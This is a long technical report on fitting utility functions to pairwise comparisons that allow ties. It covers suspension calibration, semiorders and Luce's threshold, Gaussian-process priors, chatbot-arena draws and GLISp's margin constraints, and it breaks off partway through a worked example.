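# Learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons that allow ties

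## Comparisons and the utility behind them

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons estimates how much a judge likes each of many options when the judge only says which of two options is better or that they are equivalent. The method gives each option a number, and usually provides a rule for estimating the numbers of options the judge has never seen. Engineers use it to tune machines by feel, researchers use it to rank works of art, and developers of language models use it to train the models on people's choices between two answers.

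Car suspension calibration shows why comparisons are useful. A modern suspension has a controller with a few adjustable parameters that someone must set before the car goes on sale. The standard ISO 2631-1 includes an index of ride comfort, but the industry seldom uses it, according to *Experimental Automatic Calibration of a Semi-Active Suspension Controller via Bayesian Optimization* (2020). Most manufacturers rely on test drivers with long experience of the character the company wants its cars to have. These drivers' preferences are hard to write down as a formula, so calibration often takes hours of driving. In *Active Preference Learning for Vehicle Suspensions Calibration*, Catenaro, Dubbini and colleagues (2023) replaced those hours with a few dedicated experiments, in which the user stated preferences between calibrations and an algorithm used only those answers.

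### Comparing and scoring

The driver could instead give every setting a mark out of ten. Scores seem to provide more information than comparisons, since a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two options yields a single bit, and sorting the scores recovers the choices. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, pointed out that this argument assumes people compare two things by first scoring each of them, and they tested that assumption. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned people to score the items or compare them in pairs, then converted the scores into comparisons so that they could assess both groups in the same way.

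The people who compared items did better than those who scored them in all seven tasks. On distances between cities, they were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for comparisons derived from scores. On the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements, and the rates were nearly equal (29% and 31%). Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 84 seconds for the city task against 305 for scoring. Those times cover the whole task, though, and a person who sees items in pairs may have fewer answers to give, so the time saved per answer is probably smaller than the difference in total times suggests.

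One reason for the difference is that scores need calibration. One expert gives a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same expert's standard may drift during an afternoon. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, isolated this effect by having the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings twice, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once in pairs with the answers "A wins", "tie" and "B wins". Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. It was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic dimension.

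Comparisons do not always take less effort than direct ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged how well captions fitted images, and comparisons were not significantly faster than direct ratings. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that simple ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can take less effort than comparisons, and that the usefulness of a comparison depends heavily on which two items are compared.

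Shah and colleagues also asked how much less noisy comparisons must be than scores to make up for carrying less information. Suppose n judgements are spread evenly over d items. With scores, the smallest worst-case expected squared error per item is dσ_c²/n, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. With comparisons, the error scales the same way with d and n. It is dσ_o²/n times a factor, where σ_o is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on the noise, not on the size of the problem. However, Shah and colleagues could only bound the factor, and their upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one, which is too wide a range to give a usable threshold. They advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise. A suspension engineer cannot do that, because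 comfort has no true value to check against, and has to rely on the general finding that people tend to be more consistent when they compare than when they score.

### The three-way comparison and the latent utility

Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, give the driver's answer a compact form, which later work on the same algorithm (now known as GLISp) has kept. For two options x and y, the three-way comparison π(x, y) takes one of three values:

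- −1 if the judge finds x better than y,
- 0 if the judge finds them equivalent,
- 1 if the judge finds y better than x.

The answer π(x, y) is 0 when x and y tie. Swapping the two options flips its sign, so π(x, y) = −π(y, x), and any option ties with itself. Bemporad and Piga also require preferences to be transitive, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

The answers reflect a latent utility u, which assigns each option x a number u(x) that is higher for options the judge likes better. It is latent because nobody, including the judge, observes it. In the simplest interpretation, the judge answers −1 when u(x) > u(y), 0 when u(x) = u(y), and 1 when u(x) < u(y).

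In a simulation, the experimenter can define the utility as a formula and hide it from the algorithm. Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, simulated a car driving over a bump at 30 km/h. A synthetic driver compared settings using a hidden measure of discomfort, a weighted sum of vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and the algorithm received only the results of these comparisons. In a harder version, the hidden measure also penalised the time a tyre spent without grip. The researchers' own formula, built from sensor readings, left grip out, so the algorithm could learn about it only from the driver's preferences.

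These papers minimize a cost f = −u, so they code a comparison as −1 when the first option is better, meaning that it has the lower cost. In this report, a higher u is always better, and f must be replaced with −u in any formula taken from those papers.

### When a utility exists

It is not obvious that a person's answers can come from any single number per option. The economist Gérard Debreu settled in the 1950s when they can. Three conditions on the judge's preference are enough, in the version that Previtali, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2022), in *GLISp-r*, apply to tuning problems:

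- *Completeness.* For any two options, the judge holds at least one to be as good as the other. "I cannot compare these" is not an allowed state of mind.
- *Transitivity.* If x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- *Continuity.* If x is strictly better than y, then x is also strictly better than every option close enough to y, and every option close enough to x is strictly better than y.

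Debreu's theorem states that if a preference over options described by lists of real numbers is complete, transitive and continuous, then it has a continuous utility function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Equivalent options therefore have equal utilities.

For a finite list of options, the first two conditions are enough to guarantee a utility function, because we can define u(x) as the number of options that x is at least as good as. Continuity matters once the options form a continuum, such as all positions of a dial. Varma (1989) wrote *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* to correct finance textbooks that had omitted this condition.

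The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, such as that of a driver who cares about grip first and considers comfort only when two settings have exactly equal grip. The driver's preferences are complete and transitive. A utility would have to give each level of grip its own interval of numbers, from the least comfortable setting to the most comfortable, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as levels of grip. But the levels form a continuum and the fractions are countable, so no such utility exists. The preferences violate the continuity condition because even the smallest gain in grip outweighs any loss of comfort.

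Transitivity is the condition that real judges are more likely to break, especially when ties are allowed, because many differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes an alternative that does without a utility and instead learns a function that takes two options and predicts the winner directly. Such a function can represent preferences that run in a circle, but it needs a large amount of data to learn regularities, such as transitivity, that a utility has built in.

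### An order and not a scale

Suppose u reproduces all of a judge's answers, and let g be any strictly increasing function, such as g(t) = t³ or g(t) = 10t + 7. Then u(x) > u(y) exactly when g(u(x)) > g(u(y)), and equal utilities stay equal. The transformed utility therefore gives the same answer to every possible comparison, so no further comparisons could distinguish the two. Conversely, *Continuity of Transformations* (Wakker, 1991) notes that all utilities for one preference are strictly increasing transformations of each other.

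The comparisons determine only the order of the options. If a driver ranks three settings from best to worst, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit the answers, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The middle setting is nearly as good as the best under the first set of utilities and nearly as bad as the worst under the other. The answers therefore give no basis for statements such as "twice as good" or "a small improvement".

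Zhao and colleagues computed scores for paintings from the same comparisons by two statistical procedures and mapped both sets of scores onto the scale from 1 to 5. The scores differed by 0.157 points on average when both procedures were anchored to a set of paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, and by 0.282 without those anchors. The anchors came from ratings, which are separate from the comparisons. Where no ratings exist, the unit of the scores has to come from an assumption in the model, for instance about how noisy the judge is.

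### Three settings on one dial

One small example is enough to show the calculations for every method. A suspension has one dial, and a driver has tried three settings: A at position 0, B at position 1 and C at position 2. The driver prefers A to B and finds B and C equivalent, so in the notation above, π(A, B) = −1 and π(B, C) = 0. Nobody has asked the driver to compare A and C.

If "equivalent" means exactly equal utility, then u(A) > u(B) = u(C), so the missing answer is that the driver would prefer A to C. The utilities 1, 0, 0 fit, and so do 50, 3, 3. The two answers don't constrain the utility anywhere else on the dial. A continuous utility could have a peak at position 1.5 that is higher than u(A) and still be consistent with both answers.

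Inferring the utility at position 1.5 requires an assumption about how utility varies along the dial, which is usually expressed as a kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two options are, and so how far a judgement on one bears on the other. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)), where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With ℓ = 1, the similarity of A and B is 0.61 and that of A and C is 0.14. A small ℓ allows a narrow peak at 1.5, but a large ℓ makes one implausible because it assumes that the driver's liking changes slowly as the dial turns.

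The methods use kernels in two ways. One is to build a surrogate, a single function that fits the answers given so far as closely as possible and stands in for the latent utility over all options. Bemporad and Piga's surrogate is a weighted sum of simple functions, one for each setting tried, each of which depends only on the distance from that setting. With settings A, B and C, fitting the surrogate means finding three weights.

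The other approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that describes how plausible each one is before the judge has answered anything. Each answer shifts probability towards the functions that agree with it, producing the posterior. The usual prior is a Gaussian process, under which the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel sets the covariances so that nearby options are likely to have similar utilities. At position 1.5, for example, the posterior gives a probability distribution over possible utilities, whereas a surrogate gives a single estimate.

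### Finding the best option and predicting every comparison

People fit utilities for two different purposes, and a method that suits one may work badly for the other. The engineer tuning the suspension wants the best setting and doesn't care how the poor settings rank among themselves. A best setting always exists on a dial with two end stops if the driver's preference meets Debreu's conditions. Previtali and colleagues say that the accuracy of the surrogate's predictions is not the main concern in this kind of work, since the surrogate is only used to steer the search. GLISp likewise gives comparisons that involve the best setting found so far ten times as much weight as the others.

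Predicting every comparison requires an accurate estimate of the utility everywhere. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of a person's utility for the temperature at home, which has three local peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. Finding the best temperature only requires locating the highest peak, but predicting whether the person prefers 13 degrees to 14 also requires knowing the slopes and valleys.

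Finding the best item takes far fewer comparisons than ranking all of them. A perfectly consistent judge can find the best of 50 paintings in 49 comparisons by keeping the winner each time and comparing it with the next painting. Zhao and colleagues wanted the whole order, so they had each expert judge 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 paintings on every aesthetic dimension.

How much a tie matters also depends on what the comparisons are used for. In the dial example, an engineer choosing among the three settings can pick A and ignore the tie between B and C, because neither is a candidate. But anyone predicting the driver's next answer has to reproduce that tie, and for this it matters whether the driver felt no difference between B and C or one too slight to mention.

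## What "equivalent" can mean

A driver can call settings B and C equivalent for different reasons, and each reason implies something different about u(B) − u(C). The two settings may be equally good, or the difference may be too small to notice. The driver may have misjudged them, or may like B better in one respect and C in another. The test may also have been unable to separate any two settings, for instance because the road was too smooth.

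### Five sources of a tie

Two options are certain to have exactly equal utility only when they are the same option, as when the engineer leaves the dial at B for both laps without telling the driver. The difference in utility is then zero whatever u is, so the driver's answer gives no information about u. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, proved a version of this for robots that learn from a person's choices between two movements. Their model has no tie answer, so a person who sees the same movement twice picks either one with probability one half, and the expected information is zero. This matters in practice because some earlier algorithms for choosing questions could compare a movement with itself. Such a question can still reveal something about the judge, since a driver who claims to prefer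 one of two laps at the same setting must be reacting to something other than the setting.

More often the options differ, but too little for the driver to notice. For example, one click of the dial changes the suspension only slightly, and the driver cannot feel it. The utility difference is then nonzero but within the indifference band, the range from −δ to δ, where δ is the smallest difference the driver can notice.

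Judgements can also be noisy. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of draughts that change how comfortable a room feels at a given temperature. Noise alone produces wrong preferences rather than ties, because two noisy impressions almost never coincide exactly. Combined with a threshold, it moves pairs into and out of the band. A true difference of 1.5δ might feel like 0.8δ on one lap and 2δ on the next, so the driver reports a tie and then a preference. A single tie therefore means that the true difference is probably small, but it puts no firm limit on it. Repeating the question helps, because a tie caused by noise will sometimes disappear.

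Benavoli and Azzimonti's simulation of a judge comparing home temperatures shows how closely the threshold and the noise are related. The judge's hidden utility was slightly higher at 19 degrees than at 15 or 21. The judge declared both pairs ties when allowed to answer that there was no noticeable difference, but preferred the wrong temperature in both when forced to make a noisy choice.

A tie can also come from a conflict between qualities. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone comparing two slices of avocado toast, one with better spices and the other with a crisper crust. The person may notice both differences clearly and still be unable to name a winner, so the tie does not show that any difference is small.

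Finally, some questions would produce a tie between almost any two options. Two chatbots asked for the capital of France will probably both say Paris, and a reader will call the answers equally good. The answers are about equal in quality, but the reader has learned almost nothing about which chatbot is better in general. Similarly, the utility difference between two suspension settings is near zero on a perfectly smooth road but could be large on a rough one.

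### Luce's threshold

If "equivalent" meant exactly equal utility, ties would be transitive, so whenever B tied with C and C tied with D, B would tie with D. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce rejected this consequence. In his counterexample, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each following cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so cup 400 contains five cubes. The person cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, and so ties all 400 neighbouring pairs. If ties were transitive, cup 0 would also tie with cup 400, but the person prefers cup 0.

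With exact equality, the 400 ties would force cup 0 and cup 400 to have the same utility, which contradicts the stated preference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, therefore gave up transitive ties and added a just-noticeable difference to the utility. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant threshold δ > 0, the judge prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

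and ties them when |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ δ. Suppose that utility falls by 1 for every extra cube and that δ = 0.5. Neighbouring cups then differ by 0.01, well inside the band. Cup 0 ties with every cup up to number 50, and the person prefers it to every cup from number 51 on.

The model can also use comparisons with a third cup to recover differences that the person cannot notice directly. The person ties cup 0 with cup 30, but prefers cup 0 to cup 60 and ties cup 30 with cup 60. The preference gives u(0) > u(60) + δ and the second tie gives u(30) ≤ u(60) + δ, so u(0) > u(30). If a tie meant exactly equal utility, the same three answers would contradict each other.

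The threshold δ also provides a unit. Cubing the utilities now changes some answers, because it moves some pairs of coffee cups across the threshold. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore call the utility in this model cardinal, meaning that the size of differences matters as well as their sign. For example, if a driver prefers A to B and B to C, then u(A) must exceed u(C) by more than 2δ.

This unit depends on the assumption that δ is the same everywhere. Luce's theory lets the just-noticeable difference vary with the level of utility, and there is good reason to expect that it does. According to Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is roughly proportional to its size, so an extra gram of sugar is easier to taste in a nearly unsweetened cup than in a very sweet one. Changing the utility scale can make the threshold constant. For example, if a person notices any increase in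 sugar above 20%, then minus the logarithm of the amount of sugar works as a utility with δ = log 1.2. But this scale measures how well the person can tell cups apart, and treating it as a measure of how much the person likes each cup requires a further assumption.

### Semiorders and two forbidden patterns

A threshold explains many combinations of ties and preferences that exact equality cannot, though not all of them. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, identified exactly which ones it can explain, using a simplified form of Luce's axioms. Write x ≻ y when the judge prefers x to y. The relation ≻ is a semiorder if the following hold for all options w, x, y and z:

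- x ≻ x never holds.
- If x ≻ y and z ≻ w, then x ≻ w or z ≻ y.
- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

The Scott–Suppes theorem states that a preference relation on a finite set of options is a semiorder if and only if there is a utility u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. Scott and Suppes set the threshold δ to 1, but any positive number works, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant multiplies the threshold by the same constant. In their proof, they first rank the options by indirect comparisons like the one between cup 0 and cup 30, and options share a rank only if they tie with exactly the same other options. They then assign a fraction to each option in turn.

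The restriction to finite sets is necessary. Suppose there is an endless sequence of options, each noticeably better than the one before, and one further option that is noticeably better than all of them. These preferences satisfy the three axioms, but utility must rise by more than δ at every step, so no finite number is large enough to be the best option's utility.

Each of the last two axioms excludes one pattern of answers, and adding inequalities shows why no utility could produce it. Take two separate pairs with x ≻ y and z ≻ w, and suppose that x ties with w and z ties with y. The preferences require

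u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(z) > u(w) + δ,

which add up to u(x) + u(z) > u(y) + u(w) + 2δ. The ties require

u(x) ≤ u(w) + δ and u(z) ≤ u(y) + δ,

which add up to u(x) + u(z) ≤ u(y) + u(w) + 2δ. Both sums cannot be true, whatever the value of δ.

The other forbidden pattern is a chain x ≻ y ≻ z in which all three options tie with a fourth option w. The two preferences give u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, so u(x) > u(z) + 2δ. But w ties with both x and z, so u(w) must be within δ of both u(x) and u(z). This gives u(x) ≤ u(w) + δ ≤ u(z) + 2δ, which is again a contradiction. The proof doesn't use the tie between w and y, so four answers are enough to produce the contradiction.

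An engineer who collects three-way comparisons can search the answers for these patterns directly, or fit a utility and check the slack, which is the amount by which the fitted utility violates a constraint. A single occurrence may just be a mistake by the driver. If a pattern persists when the questions are repeated, a single utility with a fixed band is the wrong model for that driver.

### Better in one respect, worse in another

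Incomparability easily produces the forbidden chain. Suppose a driver prefers one setting to another exactly when it has more of both comfort and grip. Three settings score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) for comfort and grip, so the driver prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. A fourth setting scores (0, 4). It has less comfort and more grip than each of the others, so the driver ties it with all three.

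This suggests a way to tell incomparability from a difference too small to notice, which is to improve one of two tied options twice, each time by a noticeable amount. Under a fixed band, the options can still be tied after the first improvement but not after the second, because the two improvements add more than 2δ. If the driver still can't choose after the second, the original tie did not come from nearly equal utilities.

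Benavoli and Azzimonti model such a judge with several latent utilities u₁, …, u_d in place of one. The judge prefers x to y if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every i, and reports a conflict if some of the utilities favour x and others favour y. They also allow for errors. The probability that the judge prefers x is

Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y))/s) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y))/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s measures the noise. Swapping x and y gives the probability of the opposite preference, and a conflict has whatever probability is left.

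With two utilities, this formula makes conflicts most likely when the options differ greatly in opposite directions, whereas under Luce's model a large difference rules out a tie. If the two options are identical, each preference has probability 1/4 and a conflict has probability 1/2. If x is better by 2s on one utility and worse by 2s on the other, the probability of a conflict rises to about 0.96. Fitting an indifference band to such answers would pull together the utilities of options that the judge finds very different.

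Having several criteria does not always cause incomparability. If the driver weighs comfort against grip and adds them up, the sum is an ordinary utility, and a tie means that the two sums are close. The answer "equivalent" does not distinguish this case from incomparability. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out a similar ambiguity when a person selects several options from a list. The traditional interpretation is that the selected options are equally good, while a more general one is that none of them beats another. Debreu's completeness condition assumes that options are never incomparable, and a judge limited to three answers cannot report that they are. Adding "I cannot compare these" as a fourth answer would let the judge say which kind of tie it was.

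### Why exact equality has probability zero

Someone might accept that ties have many causes and still prefer the simplest rule, u(B) = u(C), as an approximation. That rule fails under a Gaussian-process prior. Take B and C from the dial example, with the kernel used there, a lengthscale of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each utility. The similarity of B and C is 0.61, so before any answers the difference u(B) − u(C) is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance

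1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 ≈ 0.79.

A normal distribution with positive variance is continuous, so it assigns probability zero to every exact value, including 0.

Bayes' rule divides the joint probability of the answers and a given utility function by the overall probability of the answers. If a tie means exact equality, that overall probability is zero and the division is undefined. Benavoli and Azzimonti reach this result by writing the tie as two statements, u(B) ≥ u(C) and u(C) ≥ u(B). Either statement alone has positive probability, but both are true only when u(B) = u(C), which has probability zero. One can instead impose u(B) = u(C) as a constraint, much as Gaussian-process regression handles noiseless measurements. The model would still give probability zero to ties between other distinct options, however, so it could never predict one.

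A band removes the problem. The prior probability that u(B) − u(C) lies between −δ and δ is about 9% with δ = 0.1 and about 0.9% with δ = 0.01, so the width of the band determines the prior probability of a tie. Matching a driver who ties a third of all neighbouring pairs would require a δ of about 0.38.

Benavoli and Azzimonti applied the band to their simulated judge of temperatures, who gave 17 preferences and two ties. The fitted model left it uncertain whether the judge would notice a difference between 13 and 18 degrees, a pair missing from the data. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a high probability that the judge would not notice a difference.

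### What draws mean in chatbot comparisons

A band can fit any mixture of ties and preferences that forms a semiorder, but a good fit doesn't prove that the ties came from small differences. The largest body of evidence on this point comes from websites where people compare chatbots. A user types a query, two anonymous language models respond, and the user picks the better response or declares a draw. The site then updates a rating for each model, usually with a method first used in chess.

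The Elo system is the best known of these methods. If model A has rating r_A and model B has rating r_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

After the comparison, r_A changes by K(y − E), where K sets the size of the steps and y is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Suppose A is rated 1100 and B 1000, so E is 0.64. With K = 32, a draw lowers A's rating by about 4.5 points and raises B's by the same amount. A draw counts as evidence that the two models are closer than their ratings indicate.

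*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is right on three sets of real comparisons: 106,000 between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons in each set were draws. The researchers ran four rating systems through the comparisons in chronological order, predicting each outcome before updating the ratings. They did this once with all updates and once without the updates for draws. Draws still counted toward accuracy in both cases, and the systems predicted a draw whenever two models' ratings were close enough.

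Leaving out the draw updates made predictions slightly more accurate, with average relative gains of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online Bradley–Terry model, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill (the last two also track uncertainty). Removing the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from using less data. Predictions of draws also improved at every setting of the draw margin.

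The gains are small in absolute terms. On the image comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%. Always predicting a draw would give 30% to 40% accuracy, so none of the systems predicts single outcomes well.

A second analysis gives a more direct reason to doubt that draws indicate equality. If they did, closely rated models should draw more often than badly matched ones. Tang and colleagues sorted the 106,000 text comparisons by the difference between the two models' ratings and found that the chance of a draw was nearly constant, falling by only 4% to 11% even in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences. The query mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, draws were 37% more likely for the easiest queries and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, where both models are likely to reach the same answer.

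The language model GPT-4.1, rather than people, scored the difficulty and subjectivity of those queries, and only the extreme scores were clearly associated with draws. Users also compared two responses, while a model's rating summarises its performance over many queries, so two responses can be equally good even if one model is much better overall. The study is therefore strong evidence against interpreting a draw as equality between models, but it does not show whether users declare draws because the two responses are nearly equal.

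Researchers who keep ties as evidence that two options are nearly equal mostly work on problems where the judge compares the actual options. Erarslan and colleagues developed their method for tasks such as food extrusion, in which an expert compares each new sample with the previous one while it is still warm. They argue that forcing a choice misrepresents experts who see no difference. In their model, the expert perceives the true utility difference plus noise and reports a tie if the result falls within a band. The algorithm learns the width of this band from the expert's answers. The models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson also make ties most likely between options of equal utility.

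Once 10% to 20% of the answers were ties, Erarslan and colleagues' method clearly outperformed earlier ones. It even did better with some ties than with a judge who always had a preference, because the algorithm learned to avoid pairs that the judge was unlikely to tell apart. The method also chooses its next sample differently from the earlier ones, so the advantage cannot all be credited to how it treats ties. The band does not distinguish ties caused by small differences from ties caused by conflicting qualities, such as the spices and the crust of the toast.

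The results for TrueSkill give this position some support. TrueSkill already treats a draw as a difference within a margin, and it improved the least when Tang and colleagues dropped the draws. On the web-search comparisons, its accuracy rose only from 46.86% to 46.90%. Elo, which counts a draw as half a win, improved the most. Part of the harm may therefore come from Elo's crude use of draws rather than the draws themselves. But Glicko-2 has no such margin in its updates and improved almost as little as TrueSkill, so the comparison is inconclusive.

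Whether a tie is good evidence that two options are nearly equal depends largely on whether the conditions of the comparison vary. When a driver tests every setting on the same stretch of road, a tie mainly reflects the two settings and the driver's ability to tell them apart. Chatbot users ask a different question each time, so a rating system has to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the models. Tang and colleagues recommend accounting for the question's properties when updating the ratings, so that a tie on an easy question would count for less than a tie on a hard one.

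## Margin constraints

The most direct way to fit a utility function to pairwise comparisons that allow ties is to turn each answer into an inequality. If the driver prefers one setting to another, the preferred setting's utility must be clearly higher. If the driver ties two settings, their utilities must be close. A solver looks for utilities that satisfy the inequalities or violate them as little as possible. GLISp works this way and uses a single number, the margin σ, to define both "clearly higher" and "close".

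### The constraints and the objective

Bemporad and Piga impose one condition for each answer. For a utility instead of a cost, the conditions are:

- If the judge prefers x to y, then u(x) − u(y) ≥ σ − ε.
- If the judge ties x and y, then |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ σ + ε.

The margin σ is positive, and each answer has its own slack ε ≥ 0. Without a margin, a preference would only require u(x) ≥ u(y), and giving every option the same utility would satisfy all the answers. Slack allows the solver to return a utility function even when none fits every answer, which can happen when the judge was inconsistent or the surrogate is too inflexible.

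GLISp's surrogate has one weight for each of the N options tried, β₁, …, β_N. Given M answers, GLISp chooses the weights and slacks that minimise

c₁ε₁ + … + c_Mε_M + (λ/2)(β₁² + … + β_N²).

Here c_h > 0 is the penalty per unit of slack on answer h, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty on large weights. The constraints are linear in the weights and slacks. If λ = 0, the objective is also linear, so the problem is a linear programme. If λ > 0, the squared weights make it a quadratic programme. Either problem is small by modern standards. An engineer who tries 25 settings and compares each new one with the best so far collects 24 answers, which gives 49 unknowns (25 weights and 24 slacks). Each preference adds one inequality and each tie adds two, because a tie limits the difference in utility in both directions.

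The quadratic programme has exactly one solution. If two different sets of weights were equally good, their average would need no more slack and would have a smaller sum of squares, so it would be better than either. The linear programme can have many solutions. On the dial with σ = 1, utilities of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C satisfy both of the driver's answers without slack, and so do utilities of 50, 3 and 3, so both sets have an objective of zero.

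In a simplified version of the quadratic programme, each setting has its own weight, which is its utility. With σ = 1, slack penalties of 1 and a small λ, the solution is u(A) = 0.5, u(B) = −0.5 and u(C) = 0. A's utility exceeds B's by exactly the margin, since a larger difference would require larger weights. C's utility stays at zero because the tie only requires it to be within 1 of B's.

### The same problem without slack

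For any given utility, the cheapest slack is the smallest one that the constraint allows. Replacing each slack with that value leaves a problem in the weights alone, in which every answer adds a loss. Write d for u(x) − u(y). If the judge prefers x, the loss is

max(0, σ − d),

which machine-learning researchers call a hinge loss. It falls steadily until x leads by σ and is zero from then on. If the judge ties x and y, the loss is

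max(0, |d| − σ),

which is zero everywhere between −σ and σ and rises on both sides.

| d = u(x) − u(y) | Loss if the judge prefers x | Loss if the judge ties x and y |
|---|---|---|
| −σ | 2σ | 0 |
| 0 | σ | 0 |
| σ/2 | σ/2 | 0 |
| σ | 0 | 0 |
| 2σ | 0 | σ |

Bemporad and Piga also use these losses to give the method a probabilistic interpretation. Cercola and colleagues use the same constraints but square the slacks, so their losses are the squares of those in the table. Squaring penalizes one large violation more than several small ones with the same total.

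Squaring the slack also changes what it indicates. In the simplified dial problem, with Cercola and colleagues' penalty of λ times the squared weights, A's lead over B is σ/(1 + λ/2). This is below σ for every positive λ, so the fit uses some slack even though the driver's answers are consistent. With linear slack and a small λ, consistent answers need no slack.

### How much the margin matters

The margin looks like an important choice, but its effect depends on the form of the slack. Divide all the weights and slacks by σ, and write β′ and ε′ for the results. The constraints then have a margin of 1 whatever σ was. With linear slack, the objective becomes

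σ × [c₁ε′₁ + … + c_Mε′_M + (λσ/2)(β′₁² + … + β′_N²)].

The factor in front does not affect which weights are best, and only the product λσ remains inside the brackets, so two fits with the same λσ give the same utilities apart from their unit. In the simplified dial problem, A's lead over B is σ or 2/λ, whichever is smaller. The lead is 0.5 with σ = 1 and λ = 4, and 2 with σ = 4 and λ = 1, which is half the margin in both cases.

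With squared slack, every term in the objective contains σ², so σ cancels and is only a unit of measurement. σ also cancels with linear slack when λ = 0.

Copying λ from one problem to another can change the strength of the regularisation, meaning the pressure towards small weights, if σ differs. Bemporad and Piga set σ = 1 in an illustration with 25 options, but in their benchmark tests they set σ to one divided by the number of options to be tried. With 25 options and the same λ > 0, changing σ from 1 to 1/25 reduces the regularisation by a factor of 25. An engineer can avoid this by fixing σ = 1 and tuning only λ.

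### Ties that change nothing

Because the tie loss is flat inside the band, adding a tie to a quadratic programme leaves the solution unchanged if the pair is already within σ without it. In the simplified dial problem, the solution is 0.5, −0.5 and 0 with or without the driver's tie between B and C, since their difference of 0.5 is already inside the band.

If the tie were treated as an equality, u(B) = u(C), the utilities of A, B and C would be 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and A would lead C by the full margin. In the GLISp solution, A leads C by only 0.5. Previtali and colleagues describe a prediction rule that counts a difference of less than σ as a tie. Under that rule, the GLISp solution predicts that the driver will find A and C equivalent.

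The penalty on weights draws all utilities towards zero, where every preference is violated and every tie is satisfied. Preferences therefore have an effect from the start, but a tie matters only when other answers would push the pair more than σ apart. Suppose the judge prefers x to three options and prefers three other options to y. With σ = 1 and a small λ, the simplified programme gives x a utility of 0.75 and y a utility of −0.75, a difference of 1.5. If the judge also ties x with y, the utilities become 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1.

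GLISp therefore uses a tie only as evidence against a large difference. This is useful when the cause of a tie is unclear, as with draws between chatbots. But if a test driver reports after several careful laps that B and C feel the same, that report is informative, and GLISp may not use it.

### Answers that no utility fits

Suppose the driver prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C. The two preferences require

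u(A) − u(C) ≥ 2σ − ε₁ − ε₂,

while the tie requires u(A) − u(C) ≤ σ + ε₃. Together they give ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ σ, so every utility needs a total slack of at least σ.

The penalties on slack and on weights determine which answers are violated. With linear slack, penalized equally for all three answers, the solver can put A, B and C a full margin apart and violate the tie by σ, or put them half a margin apart and violate each preference by σ/2. Total slack is σ either way, but a small weight penalty λ > 0 favours the second solution because its utilities are smaller. With squared slack and almost no penalty on weights, each of the three answers is violated by σ/3.

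Penalizing violations unequally can move the whole violation onto one answer. GLISp, for example, penalizes violations ten times as heavily in comparisons with the best option so far. If A is that option, the solution with the lowest total penalty satisfies both of A's comparisons and gives B and C equal utility, which overrides the driver's preference for B. This makes sense for finding the best setting, but not for predicting every comparison.

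### One difference read as both a preference and a tie

Some contradictory answers require no slack at all. Take four options with u(a) = u(c) = 1 and u(b) = u(d) = 0, and let σ = 1. These utilities satisfy the constraints for all of the following answers:

- The judge prefers a to b and c to d.
- The judge ties a with d and b with c.

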